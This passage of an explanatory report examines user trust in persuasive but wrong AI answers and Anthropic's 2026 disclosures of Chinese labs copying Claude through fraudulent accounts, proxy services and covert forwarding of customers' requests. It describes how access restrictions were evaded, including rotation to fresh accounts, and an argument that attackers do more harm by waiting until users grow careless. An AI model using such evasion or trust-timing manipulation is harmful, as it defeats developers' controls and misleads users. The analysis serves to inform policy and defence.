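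In this example, ignoring the score makes sense only if the contractor has corrupted more than 20 per cent of the scores, which is the doctors' own error rate. The threshold would change if one kind of mistake were worse than the other, as it may be when a very sick patient goes without a monitored bed. To show whether a warning left patients better off, an experiment would have to record which scores the doctors rejected as well as whether their trust fell.

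### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether people trust wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation. They recruited 205 people from an American university and an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

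Across all the questions, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower than right ones, roughly 4.4 against 4.75, so people could tell them apart somewhat, but not well. They also rated right answers not far above the midpoint of 4, so the experiment showed signs of under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

The paper's headline finding, that trust in right and wrong answers was nearly identical, is stronger but applies only to the roughly 65 per cent of ratings that participants based on the explanation. In those ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59. When participants relied on what they already knew, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Grouping ratings by the reason given partly creates this pattern, because someone who recognises a wrong answer will tend to cite prior knowledge, which leaves the explanation group with people who could not tell the answer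 was wrong. The difference of 0.37 better summarises what happened to the participants as a whole.

Their ability to tell right from wrong varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
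| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 for trust and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions wrong answers scored about 0.2 points higher than right ones. If participants simply couldn't tell the two apart, they would have rated them equally, so something else must have favoured the wrong answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in factual subjects can easily sound authoritative. The medical result is limited evidence about doctors, because the participants were not doctors. A cardiologist would presumably catch errors that they missed, though perhaps not in an unfamiliar specialty.

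The main comparison also changes two things at once, because the wrong answers came with different arguments from the right ones. A high rating for a wrong answer may mean that the explanation persuaded the person, or only that the person did not know the right answer. The statistical tests on the averages treat all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 40 of them, so the small differences are less certain than they appear.

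Fan and colleagues count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable, because they gave wrong answers the highest average rating of any group, 4.61. But they gave right answers 5.78, and this difference of 1.17 points is much larger than the average for all participants, so they did rather well at matching their trust to whether an answer was right. Someone who rated every answer 2 would avoid being persuaded by wrong answers but would get no benefit from the AI. The ratings of participants aged 18 to 24 are a clearer sign of weakness, because they differed by only 0.14 points between right and wrong answers.

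All these figures measure stated trust. Participants did not have to act on an answer and lost nothing if it was wrong. A doctor who rates their trust in a score at 4 may still follow it on a busy night, since studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed in 2025 found that people under time pressure tend to go along with an AI. The AI in the experiment was also wrong three-quarters of the time, far more often than any product a hospital would keep using.

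### Whether trust falls and recovers

In *Position*, Fan and colleagues argued that attacks on a system with human users are self-limiting, because users who notice a few obvious errors stop relying on the model and the attacker can no longer influence their decisions. An attacker might therefore do more harm by waiting until a run of good answers has made users careless. Earlier studies of human behaviour support parts of this argument, but the paper tested the effect of timing only in simulations.

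The 2026 experiment found almost no such reaction from one question to the next. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong changed the next rating by 0.01 points. The two papers are compatible if the reaction depends on people seeing the error. Participants in the experiment were not told which answers were wrong, so many of them probably had no reason to become more cautious. Trust did fall gradually, by 0.005 points per question or about 0.2 points over the 45-minute session, which could reflect growing suspicion or boredom.

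Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell sharply after repeated "detected" attacks and recovered after runs of good answers. The next rating averaged 4.1 after one detected attack and about 2.0 after ten in a row. But they counted an attack as detected whenever the participant gave a rating of 1 to 3, so someone who distrusts everything will produce a long run of low ratings and then another, without any change in attitude.

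The evidence that trust recovers has the same weakness. Participants' next rating rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 as the run of good answers before it grew to ten. But each participant saw only ten right answers, randomly mixed with 30 wrong ones, and the chance of all ten coming in a row is about one in 27 million. The runs were more likely runs of high ratings than of right answers, so the reported recovery would also reflect some people being more trusting than others.

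Asking people about AI in general before and after the session avoids this problem. Most participants gave the same answer both times. About 10 per cent moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11 per cent moved the other way. Thirty wrong answers in 45 minutes had little overall effect on participants' general trust in AI. To measure recovery properly, researchers would have to reveal the errors, then supply correct answers for a while and record when each person started following the advice again.

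### News of a leak or a copied model

The participants in this experiment saw wrong answers, but nobody told them that a model had leaked personal data or that a rival had copied it. The results therefore cannot support the broader claim that manipulation, leaks and copying all erode trust. Leaks and copying each need a separate test. For leaks, researchers could give two groups of doctors identical scores, tell one group that outsiders had recovered patients' records from the model, and count how often each group followed the scores. If the informed group followed them less often, it would be under-relying on the model, since the scores would be as accurate as before. The experiment would have to record separately whether the doctors stopped sending charts to the company, because that could be a sensible way to protect patients.

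News that a model was copied is harder to interpret, because an accurate copy would help the contractor manipulate the original. After such a theft, a doctor could reasonably check surprising scores more carefully, but would probably make more mistakes by ignoring every score.

A hospital that buys the rival's copy has a different reason for caution. The copy may give different answers from the original, so the original's record of accuracy is weak evidence of the copy's accuracy. The same applies to a user whose intermediary secretly replaces the model the user chose with another.

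## Copying campaigns observed against commercial models

Someone copying a model covertly has to get access that its owner would refuse, and then collect answers without being noticed. In 2026 Anthropic made three disclosures about companies that it said had done both, at least for a while, and had used its Claude models to train their own. These disclosures are the most detailed public evidence of copying outside the laboratory, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, the alleged victim.

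### The three disclosures

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through intermediaries. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, but in some of them it had Claude grade other answers, producing grades that a developer can use to reward a model during training. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

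On 10 June the company wrote to the two senior members of the US Senate's banking committee about a larger campaign. The letter attributed about 28.8 million exchanges and some 25,000 fake accounts to operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

The third disclosure came on 10 September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives new counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

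| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | – |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | – |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
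| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

The June and September figures for Alibaba cannot be added together, because both include the weeks from 1 May to 5 June. If the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly, about 23 million of them appear in both counts. The other 128 million in the September figure would then fall in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba's use of Claude more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later identified traffic it had missed. The February counts have no dates, but Anthropic published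 them before any of the September periods began, so the two sets do not overlap.

The numbers of accounts are harder to combine because several companies often used the same intermediaries. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, adds the February and June figures to get about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba, so the total may count some accounts twice, and a few exchanges listed under one company may belong to another.

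### Customers whose requests went to Claude

The copying in the hospital example did not harm patients at first, but the copying described in the September disclosure exposed people's data from the start, because the copiers queried the model with their own customers' requests.

Moonshot sells a family of models called Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, sent requests that contained internal code and working login credentials from several major companies.

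DeepSeek allegedly tagged customers who were using its models through other companies' programming tools, and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude. One of these customers worked for a Chinese technology company and had uploaded the specifications and strategic aims of the company's main AI programme. Another was handling data for an agency linked to the Russian Ministry of Defence, and their requests exposed live credentials for a government database.

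Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but it kept the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training material. The conversations contained names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached Xiaomi through routing services, which let a developer send requests to many companies' models from one account and are popular in Europe and the United States. Anthropic says it has no sign that Americans' data was among the material. Xiaomi had offered the model free for a trial period and then extended the offer. Anthropic suspects it did so partly to attract conversations worth replaying.

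Some of the people exposed had not used any of these products. One Kimi customer, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person being followed was behaving abnormally. Engineers working for a Chinese police department used DeepSeek to build a tool that uses national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. The people in such records did not choose the software or know about it.

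Anthropic received all this data. Its staff examined the requests, and it has published descriptions of several. For the engineer at the state-owned enterprise, the immediate breach of confidence is that an American company could read the credentials. The intermediaries that carried the requests could also have kept copies. A conversation with Xiaomi's model might therefore have passed through four organisations (the routing service, Xiaomi, an intermediary and Anthropic), although the user knew of only two.

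Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding, and it thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. If customers had agreed to it in the small print, the legal position would be different, as a later section discusses. Even so, an engineer who pasted in live passwords presumably did not expect them to go to a competitor.

### The market in proxy services

Proxy services, which Chinese customers call "transfer stations", resell access to a model and can hide who is using it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises an account of this market by the writer Zilan Qian. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as AI companies, and they pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price.

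At an 80 per cent discount, a customer pays $20 for $100 worth of access, so the seller must cover the other $80 or avoid paying it. Some sellers collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, or divide one subscription among several people. Some also sell customers' requests and the model's answers to companies that want training data. Anthropic adds that proxy services use stolen payment cards and access keys, so legitimate customers whose keys were stolen pay some of the bill.

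SenseTime and MiniMax, the two companies without counts in the September disclosure, allegedly relied on this market in other ways. SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged what their users wrote. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect conversations. That is plausible, but a company could also hide its name because it was reselling a rival's product against the rival's terms.

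Copying through purchased conversations is also the hardest kind to notice, because the original requests came from real people with real tasks and look nothing like a copying campaign. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, likewise says that direct attacks may be simple to stop by comparison. However, the existence of a proxy service is weak evidence of copying. SCSP notes that not every customer of such a service is distilling, and according to Uren, most simply want to use a model that they cannot buy at home.

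### Choosing one model and getting another

Forwarding the requests may have harmed some customers' privacy while improving their answers. An engineer who chose Kimi and received an answer from one of Anthropic's strongest models may have got better code than they paid for, but they lost the ability to judge what they were using. 林 (2026) observes in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that if Claude wrote an answer, the user's opinion of that answer is partly an opinion of Claude.

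Suppose the hospital tests a letter summariser on 1,000 referral letters. The supplier's own model summarises 80 per cent of letters correctly. The supplier secretly sends 400 of the letters to a better model, which gets 95 per cent right.

| | Letters | Wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to the better model | 400 | 20 |
| Handled by the supplier's model | 600 | 120 |
| What the hospital sees in the trial | 1,000 | 140 |
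| After the forwarding stops | 1,000 | 200 |

The hospital measures 86 per cent accuracy and signs a contract on that basis. Some weeks later, the owner of the better model closes the supplier's accounts, and wrong summaries rise by more than 40 per cent. The hospital was careful, but it now trusts the product too much because it had tested a mixture of two products. It would have no warning of the change, which the supplier would have a reason not to disclose.

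If DeepSeek forwarded requests mainly from people who used outside programming tools, as alleged, then programmers, who often publish comparisons of models, were the most likely to be rating Claude under DeepSeek's name. Anyone who ran DeepSeek's published model on their own computers would have avoided this problem. As 林 points out, users can test a downloadable model by itself, but only the supplier's records show which model answered a request to an online service.

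Uren reports that substitution also happens in the other direction, with some proxy services charging for a leading model but sending requests to a cheaper one. Customers who think they are using Claude may decide it is worse than its reputation, and Anthropic would then lose their trust because of answers Claude did not write. Nobody seems to have measured how common either kind of substitution is, or how customers reacted when they learned of it.

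### What the US agencies, OpenAI and Google add

OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints before Anthropic. Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. According to Uren, Google complained that month about coordinated campaigns against its models. These accounts don't include counts comparable to Anthropic's, but the two complaints make it less likely that Anthropic misread unusual traffic on its own service.

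*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to produce Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said the accusation lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

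On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's third disclosure, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a fuller accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. They allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

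Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's disclosures. This overlap is only limited confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs. The agencies' claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok must have come from other sources.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for the R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, before most of the listed models existed. It later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain why the list includes models newer than the original R1, but not why it includes models released after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers free under a permissive licence,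 so training on its outputs would not normally need OpenAI's permission. These may be errors in a document that is right about the main point, but they suggest that readers should not treat every entry as established fact.

The agencies and Anthropic also differ about Fable 5. The agencies state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi K3. In its September account, Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older and weaker line of models. It describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and says Zhipu gave up. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but the July accusation is the least well supported of the major accusations.

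### Denials, silence and a Chinese investigation

The accused companies have mostly not replied. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After the September disclosure, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a query that arrived outside office hours, as 林 notes. Silence is poor evidence of guilt or innocence, since even an innocent company facing possible sanctions and lawsuits would be well advised to say nothing.

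In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who defended distillation as a widely used technique and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is widely used, and Jacob Klein, who leads its threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models. Anthropic objects to the lack of permission, the fake accounts and how a competitor uses the answers, and Tian does not address these objections in his argument.

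China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims baseless in fact and in law and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). On 9 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked Washington to stop smearing the country. Both ministries were responding to US agencies, before Anthropic published its claim that Chinese companies were forwarding their customers' data, so their denials do not cover that claim.

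The Chinese government seems to have taken that claim seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was investigating both companies. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reports that the regulator had summoned all seven companies Anthropic named, but soon focused on these two because of the examples in the disclosure. Officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff. According to Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), the government was worried about the exposure of sensitive military, police and corporate data to the United States. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on a penalty.

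The investigation matters for the evidence because the regulator can inspect what DeepSeek's and Moonshot's servers did with a customer's request, which neither Anthropic nor an outside researcher can see. But an investigation does not prove that the forwarding happened, and the reports of this investigation rest on unnamed sources. Alibaba, which has by far the largest count, is not a focus of the investigation. Its alleged campaign took answers from an American company and, as far as Anthropic has described it, did not forward customers' data.

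### How Anthropic identified the companies

Proxy services exist to hide their customers, so Anthropic had to recognise that many accounts were working together before it could attribute the traffic. Any one of the requests could have come from an ordinary customer, but the accounts Anthropic described in February shared payment methods, had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, and asked for variations of the same task tens of thousands of times.

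Anthropic then used network addresses and the technical data attached to each request to connect the group of accounts to a company. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published plans for new products. In some cases, other AI developers had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all the attributions.

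The evidence probably shows that people at these companies used Claude in ways Anthropic had forbidden. It is less certain that every exchange in a company's total belongs to a copying campaign. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Chinese programmers also buy access for their own work, and an Alibaba engineer who used Claude to fix an unrelated bug might be hard to tell from one who was collecting answers. SCSP treats the counts as lower bounds, which makes sense if Anthropic missed some accounts, but counting unrelated use as copying would inflate them.

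Outsiders can check very little of this. They can compare release dates with the alleged timing, investigate the shell company, or compare an online service with the downloadable version of the same model. But they would need Anthropic's logs to count the exchanges, and SCSP describes the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret the figures: it competes with the accused companies, it argues that copying strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and in June it asked lawmakers to penalise the laboratories responsible.

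On the other hand, the disclosure includes embarrassing failures of Anthropic's defences, which the company might have left out if it were inventing a story for lawmakers. Anthropic says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and that Alibaba moved to a second group of accounts when Anthropic closed the first.

### Why a count of exchanges does not measure ability gained

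Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students. None of the experiments described earlier suggests that a student's ability would keep growing in proportion to the number of exchanges. Gudibande and colleagues found that more conversations of the same kind did not help at all, though they studied much weaker models.

Many of the exchanges served purposes other than producing training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot used Claude to answer customers and saved at least some of the exchanges, but Anthropic does not say what share. Alibaba also used Claude to help build software for training models. A single answer that fixed a fault in that software might have helped Alibaba more than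 thousands of saved conversations, but it would count as one exchange.

The count can also be too low. There is no figure for SenseTime because the conversations it allegedly bought were ordinary exchanges between Claude and other people. If each conversation was sold to several buyers, one exchange in Anthropic's logs could have been used to train several models.

Progress on public tests also does not show how much Chinese companies gained by copying. SCSP tracks the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the US agencies allege that several campaigns were under way during that last period. The gap might have grown more without them. SCSP warns that the scores cannot separate what Chinese engineers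 achieved on their own from what they gained by distillation. The agencies conclude that copying is the core of these companies' work, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which cannot separate the two either.

A direct way to measure how much a model gained from Claude's answers would be to train the same starting model twice, with and without them, as DeepSeek did with answers from R1. The accused companies have the material to do this but no reason to publish the result. Anthropic could approximate the test by training a public model on exchanges from its own logs. It reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no scores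 for these experiments, so they support the claim that such copying can work but don't show how much Qwen or Kimi gained from Claude.

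## Estimates of what copying costs a developer

People arguing about the cost of copying often confuse three amounts: what the original model cost to build, what the copier saved, and how much profit the developer lost. Even if Anthropic knew exactly how much Qwen or Kimi had gained from Claude's answers, it would not know how much money it had lost.

### Three different amounts

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion building a model, then earns $100 million a month from it after running costs but before recovering the cost of building it. A rival would need $500 million to match the model's abilities on its own. By training on the model's answers, the rival matches them for $100 million and three months sooner. It therefore takes 10 per cent of the developer's profit for three extra months.

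lost profit = 3 months × $100 million × 10% = $30 million

| Amount | In this example |
|---|---|
| Cost of building the original | $2 billion |
| Copier's saving | $400 million |
| Developer's lost profit | $30 million |

The loss would still be $30 million if the model had cost $50 million or $10 billion to build, because the developer had spent that money before the rival appeared. The amount the copier saves is also a poor guide to the developer's loss. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a copy that only Chinese companies buy would take few sales from Anthropic, however much the copier saved.

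Lost revenue is larger than lost profit, because the developer no longer has to serve the customers who leave. If customers pay $200 million a month and running the model costs $100 million, losing a tenth of the customers for three months cuts revenue by $60 million and profit by $30 million. Developments Today's *A competitive industry finds common cause* cites a Bloomberg report that American authorities estimate illicit copying costs the country's AI laboratories billions of dollars a year in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller.

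A developer can also lose money without losing customers. If it cut its prices by 10 per cent to keep them all, it would give up $20 million a month, twice what it would lose if a tenth of them left.

The cost of building a model matters when a developer decides whether to build the next one. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that American laboratories spend billions on training and can recover the money only if their models' abilities stay exclusive for a while. If the model in the example earns $100 million a month for two years, the total is $2.4 billion, and losing $30 million hardly changes the decision. But if cheap copies halved the profit throughout the second year, the total would fall to $1.8 billion, and the developer would have been better off not building the model. The argument depends on how much copies reduce profits,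 and for how long.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Most published estimates are of how much the copier saves. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a laboratory could use distillation to keep up with competitors that have ten times as much computing power. The question was practical because Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

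| Evidence | Apparent saving | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Several times less initial training for the same science score, and at least a hundred times less for the same mathematics score | The saving varies enormously between the two tests |
| Olmo 3, an open American model | A sixth as many training tokens as the best comparable open models | Distillation was only one part of the method |
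| OpenAI's "mini" models | Perhaps several times fewer parameters than the originals | Epoch AI inferred the sizes from the models' speed, and the small models do much worse on some tests |

Epoch AI's estimate, which it called a weak guess, is that distillation can probably make a laboratory's computing power go several times further, but not ten times, across a broad range of abilities. The examples behind the estimate measure different things, and it is unclear how savings in tokens or parameters translate into savings in computing power.

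If the leader spends $1 billion on computing and its rival spends $100 million, a fourfold saving from copying gives the rival the equivalent of $400 million of computing, still $600 million less than the leader. But the rival may match the leader in a narrow field, such as school mathematics, where the saving seems to be much greater.

Epoch AI also describes limits on what a copyist can do. A model one-hundredth the size of the original would probably not match its broad range of abilities. Developers can keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

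People confuse the three amounts when they discuss the best-known figure in this debate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training its V3 model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. This criticism is fair if it refers to what DeepSeek paid for the American models' answers, since that was part of DeepSeek's own costs. The money American companies spent on those models is the cost of building the originals. Adding it to DeepSeek's figure would show how much DeepSeek benefited from their spending, but not what DeepSeek spent or what those companies lost.

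### Core of the work or one factor among several

The people who think copying matters most emphasise what the copier gains, especially time. According to The Standard, Anthropic argued in its June letter to two senators that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most advanced models, sooner. The agencies describe significantly shorter development times and lower spending, but their summary doesn't quantify either. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, argues that the expected cost to a copier is trivial next to the value of the abilities it takes.

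Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, thinks the gain from copying another model's answers is limited and shrinking. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) bases this on the order in which developers train a model. After initial training on large amounts of text, the model learns to imitate perhaps a million worked examples. Copied answers help at this stage, especially in a field that is new to the laboratory. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, another model's answers cannot replace the model's own attempts. This stage now contributes more to final performance than it used to, so Lambert expects copied examples to matter less.

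A stronger model could still grade the attempts, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek. Lambert doubts that this helps much, and thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use for it. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and researchers who build fully open models have sometimes got better results from a smaller one.

Lambert had been less dismissive of the larger campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after Anthropic's first disclosure in February. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of worked examples for Olmo 3. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but warned that adding another model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges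 seemed too few to matter.

That last judgement is out of date, because Anthropic has since attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. But the argument about training stages does not depend on the count, and it helps to identify the disagreement, which is whether more reinforcement learning could achieve the same result without copied examples. If it could, copying saves a laboratory time and computing power. If reinforcement learning would stall without a good starting point, copying gives the laboratory abilities it could not otherwise have.

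In DeepSeek's comparison, a student model learned more from R1's answers than from its own trial and error, which is some evidence for the second possibility. But the student was small, and the test did not show what more computing power would have achieved.

Lambert also contradicts the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, which Lambert thinks left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect.

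The technology blog Interconnected agrees that cutting off access would do only temporary damage, but for a different reason. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and other experts to write training examples. The author argues that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot copy because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use their parent company's data. If copying became impossible, China could build its own data industry.

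On this account, a copier saves the difference between what the answers cost and what experts would charge to write equivalent ones. This explanation fits the three companies Anthropic named in February, but it fits less well with Anthropic's later accusations, in which Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had by far the highest count.

Some Chinese models have also outperformed the models they supposedly copied. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by covert distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this claim on ten private hacking exercises based on unpublished security flaws. GLM 5.1, which Zhipu allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, though newer American models did better still.

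The flaws were not public, so Zhipu could hardly have prepared for the test. Either Zhipu added much of its own work or it selected and refined Claude's answers very well. Either way, the number of copied answers would be a poor measure of where the model's ability came from.

People with inside knowledge also disagree. In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in the answer it gave.

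Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that distillation is mainstream in industry. One team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Such documents are good evidence of what developers do, but not of how much worse their models would have been without distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should answer that question before they restrict AI models further.

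### Gaps between open and closed models

Researchers can measure how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat this gap as a sign of what copying achieves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

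| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The gap grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gaps longer.

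Other measurements give different results. Epoch AI once estimated the average gap at three months on its own index, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

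Estimates also depend on the choice of test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Distillation aimed at public tests could produce this difference, but so could any other way of preparing for them.

Whatever the true gap is, it shows when a rival arrived. A developer's loss depends on how much later the rival would have arrived without copying, which nobody can observe. In the example above, each month of earlier arrival cost the developer $10 million. If the measured gap is four months, all of these cases are possible:

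| Gap without copying | Time saved by copying | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | Nothing |
| 7 months | 3 months | $30 million |
| 10 months | 6 months | $60 million |

Raschka's figures illustrate the difficulty. Llama 3.1 had one of the shortest gaps, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies accuse Meta, so a developer can evidently get close to the leaders without a covert campaign. Amazon's Ergo was 111 days further behind at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Copying might explain that, but so might differences in staff, experience, computing power and when each company chose to publish.

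Changes in the gap over time are also hard to interpret, because it could narrow if copyists improve or if the leaders slow down or keep their best models private.

### Prices, revenue and investors

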